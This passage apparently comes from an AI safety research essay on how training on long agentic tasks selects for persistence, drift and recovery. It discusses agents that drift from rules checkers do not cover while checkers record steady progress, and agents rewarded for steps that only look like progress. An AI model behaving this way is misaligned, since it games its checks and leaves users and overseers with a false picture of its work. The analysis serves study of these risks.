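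Drift, the opposite of persistent steering, appears to have been common in agents until recently. Alex Mallen, one of the two researchers behind the behavioral selection model, remarked in 2026 that AI systems tend to break down in very long contexts, where errors often accumulate instead of being corrected. He said this in passing and gave no data, but it matches METR's reading of failed runs and reports of agents repeating themselves. Mallen also expects AI systems to influence one another's aims, somewhat as people do through culture, once they are coherent and stable enough over long periods, so present drift would delay that influence.

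In the setback formula, drift counts as a setback and coming back to the task as a recovery. Outcome reward on long tasks should therefore reduce drift, so long as the agent sometimes succeeds and the drift costs it reward. But an agent can drift from a rule without losing any reward, as in the example of the forbidden folder. Training on outcomes would then make the agent hold more firmly to the instructions that the checker covers but not to the rest, so the user would see drift while the checker recorded steady progress.

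Researchers who study drift can easily overlook forgotten instructions if they test only whether an agent still pursues its main objective. An agent can pass that test after a thousand turns while ignoring half of what it was told at the start. OpenAI addresses this problem by training models to remember instructions.

### How far task growth implies stronger selection

A longer time horizon doesn't by itself show that an agent recovers better from setbacks. If setbacks strike at a constant rate and tasks that take people longer take agents proportionally more steps, the horizon is inversely proportional to $e(1-r)$, where $e$ is the setback rate and $r$ is the share of setbacks that the agent overcomes. A sixteenfold rise, as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, could come from cutting the setback rate to one sixteenth with no change in recovery. It could also come from recovery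 alone, if $r$ rose from 50% to 97%, or from cutting the setback rate to a quarter while $r$ rose from 50% to 87.5%. Better pretraining and better software around the model could also have contributed.

Longer tasks become more useful for training as agents improve. In OpenAI's figures for tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate was 13% in March and 35% in October. If a developer trained on similar tasks, all equally hard, in groups of eight attempts, 67% of groups would contain both successes and failures at the March rate, compared with 97% at the October rate. The training signal is weak when nearly every attempt fails, so an agent that learned little from tasks of this length in the spring could learn a good deal from them by the autumn. Some tasks are far harder than others, so both percentages would be lower in practice.

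The number of attempts matters too. If the horizon doubles every four months and a developer lengthens training tasks to match, each attempt becomes eight times longer in a year. With ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning, the developer could run 1.25 times as many attempts as before, but with four times as much, it could run only half as many. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but it can't keep up that pace once it is a large part. Lengthening every task at the rate of METR's trend would then mean fewer and fewer attempts, each with a signal of about the same strength. Agents may come to need fewer tokens for the same work, which would offset some of the loss.

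Developers are also changing how they score long attempts. In their survey, Chen and colleagues repeatedly find that a single result at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by scoring individual steps. If those step scores are derived from final results, most of the pressure toward steering remains, while step-by-step approval of the kind MONA uses removes much of it. An outsider who knows only that tasks have become longer can't tell which kind of score a developer uses.

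Chen and colleagues raise a related concern that researchers may train and evaluate agents using similar assumptions about progress. An agent rewarded for steps that look like progress would then also score well on a test that counts such steps, even if it got no closer to finishing. Success on the whole task is a cleaner measure, although the survey notes that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or leaked answers.

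The case for stronger selection is best in coding, where programs can check the results, developers have done a great deal of reinforcement learning, and task length has grown fastest. OpenAI has also described a model that keeps going where its predecessors gave up. Each of these facts has other possible explanations, but together they make it more likely than not that training now selects for recovery more strongly than it did in 2023. They give little indication of how much more, and a doubling of the time horizon does not imply a doubling of the selection pressure.

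The case is much weaker for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. Trainers have few reliable final scores for such work, so agents have had less opportunity to learn persistence from it. METR's finding that models still do poorly on these tasks fits this explanation. Persistence learned on code might still carry over, and agents would then be persistent at work where trainers had no good score to use in correcting their aims.
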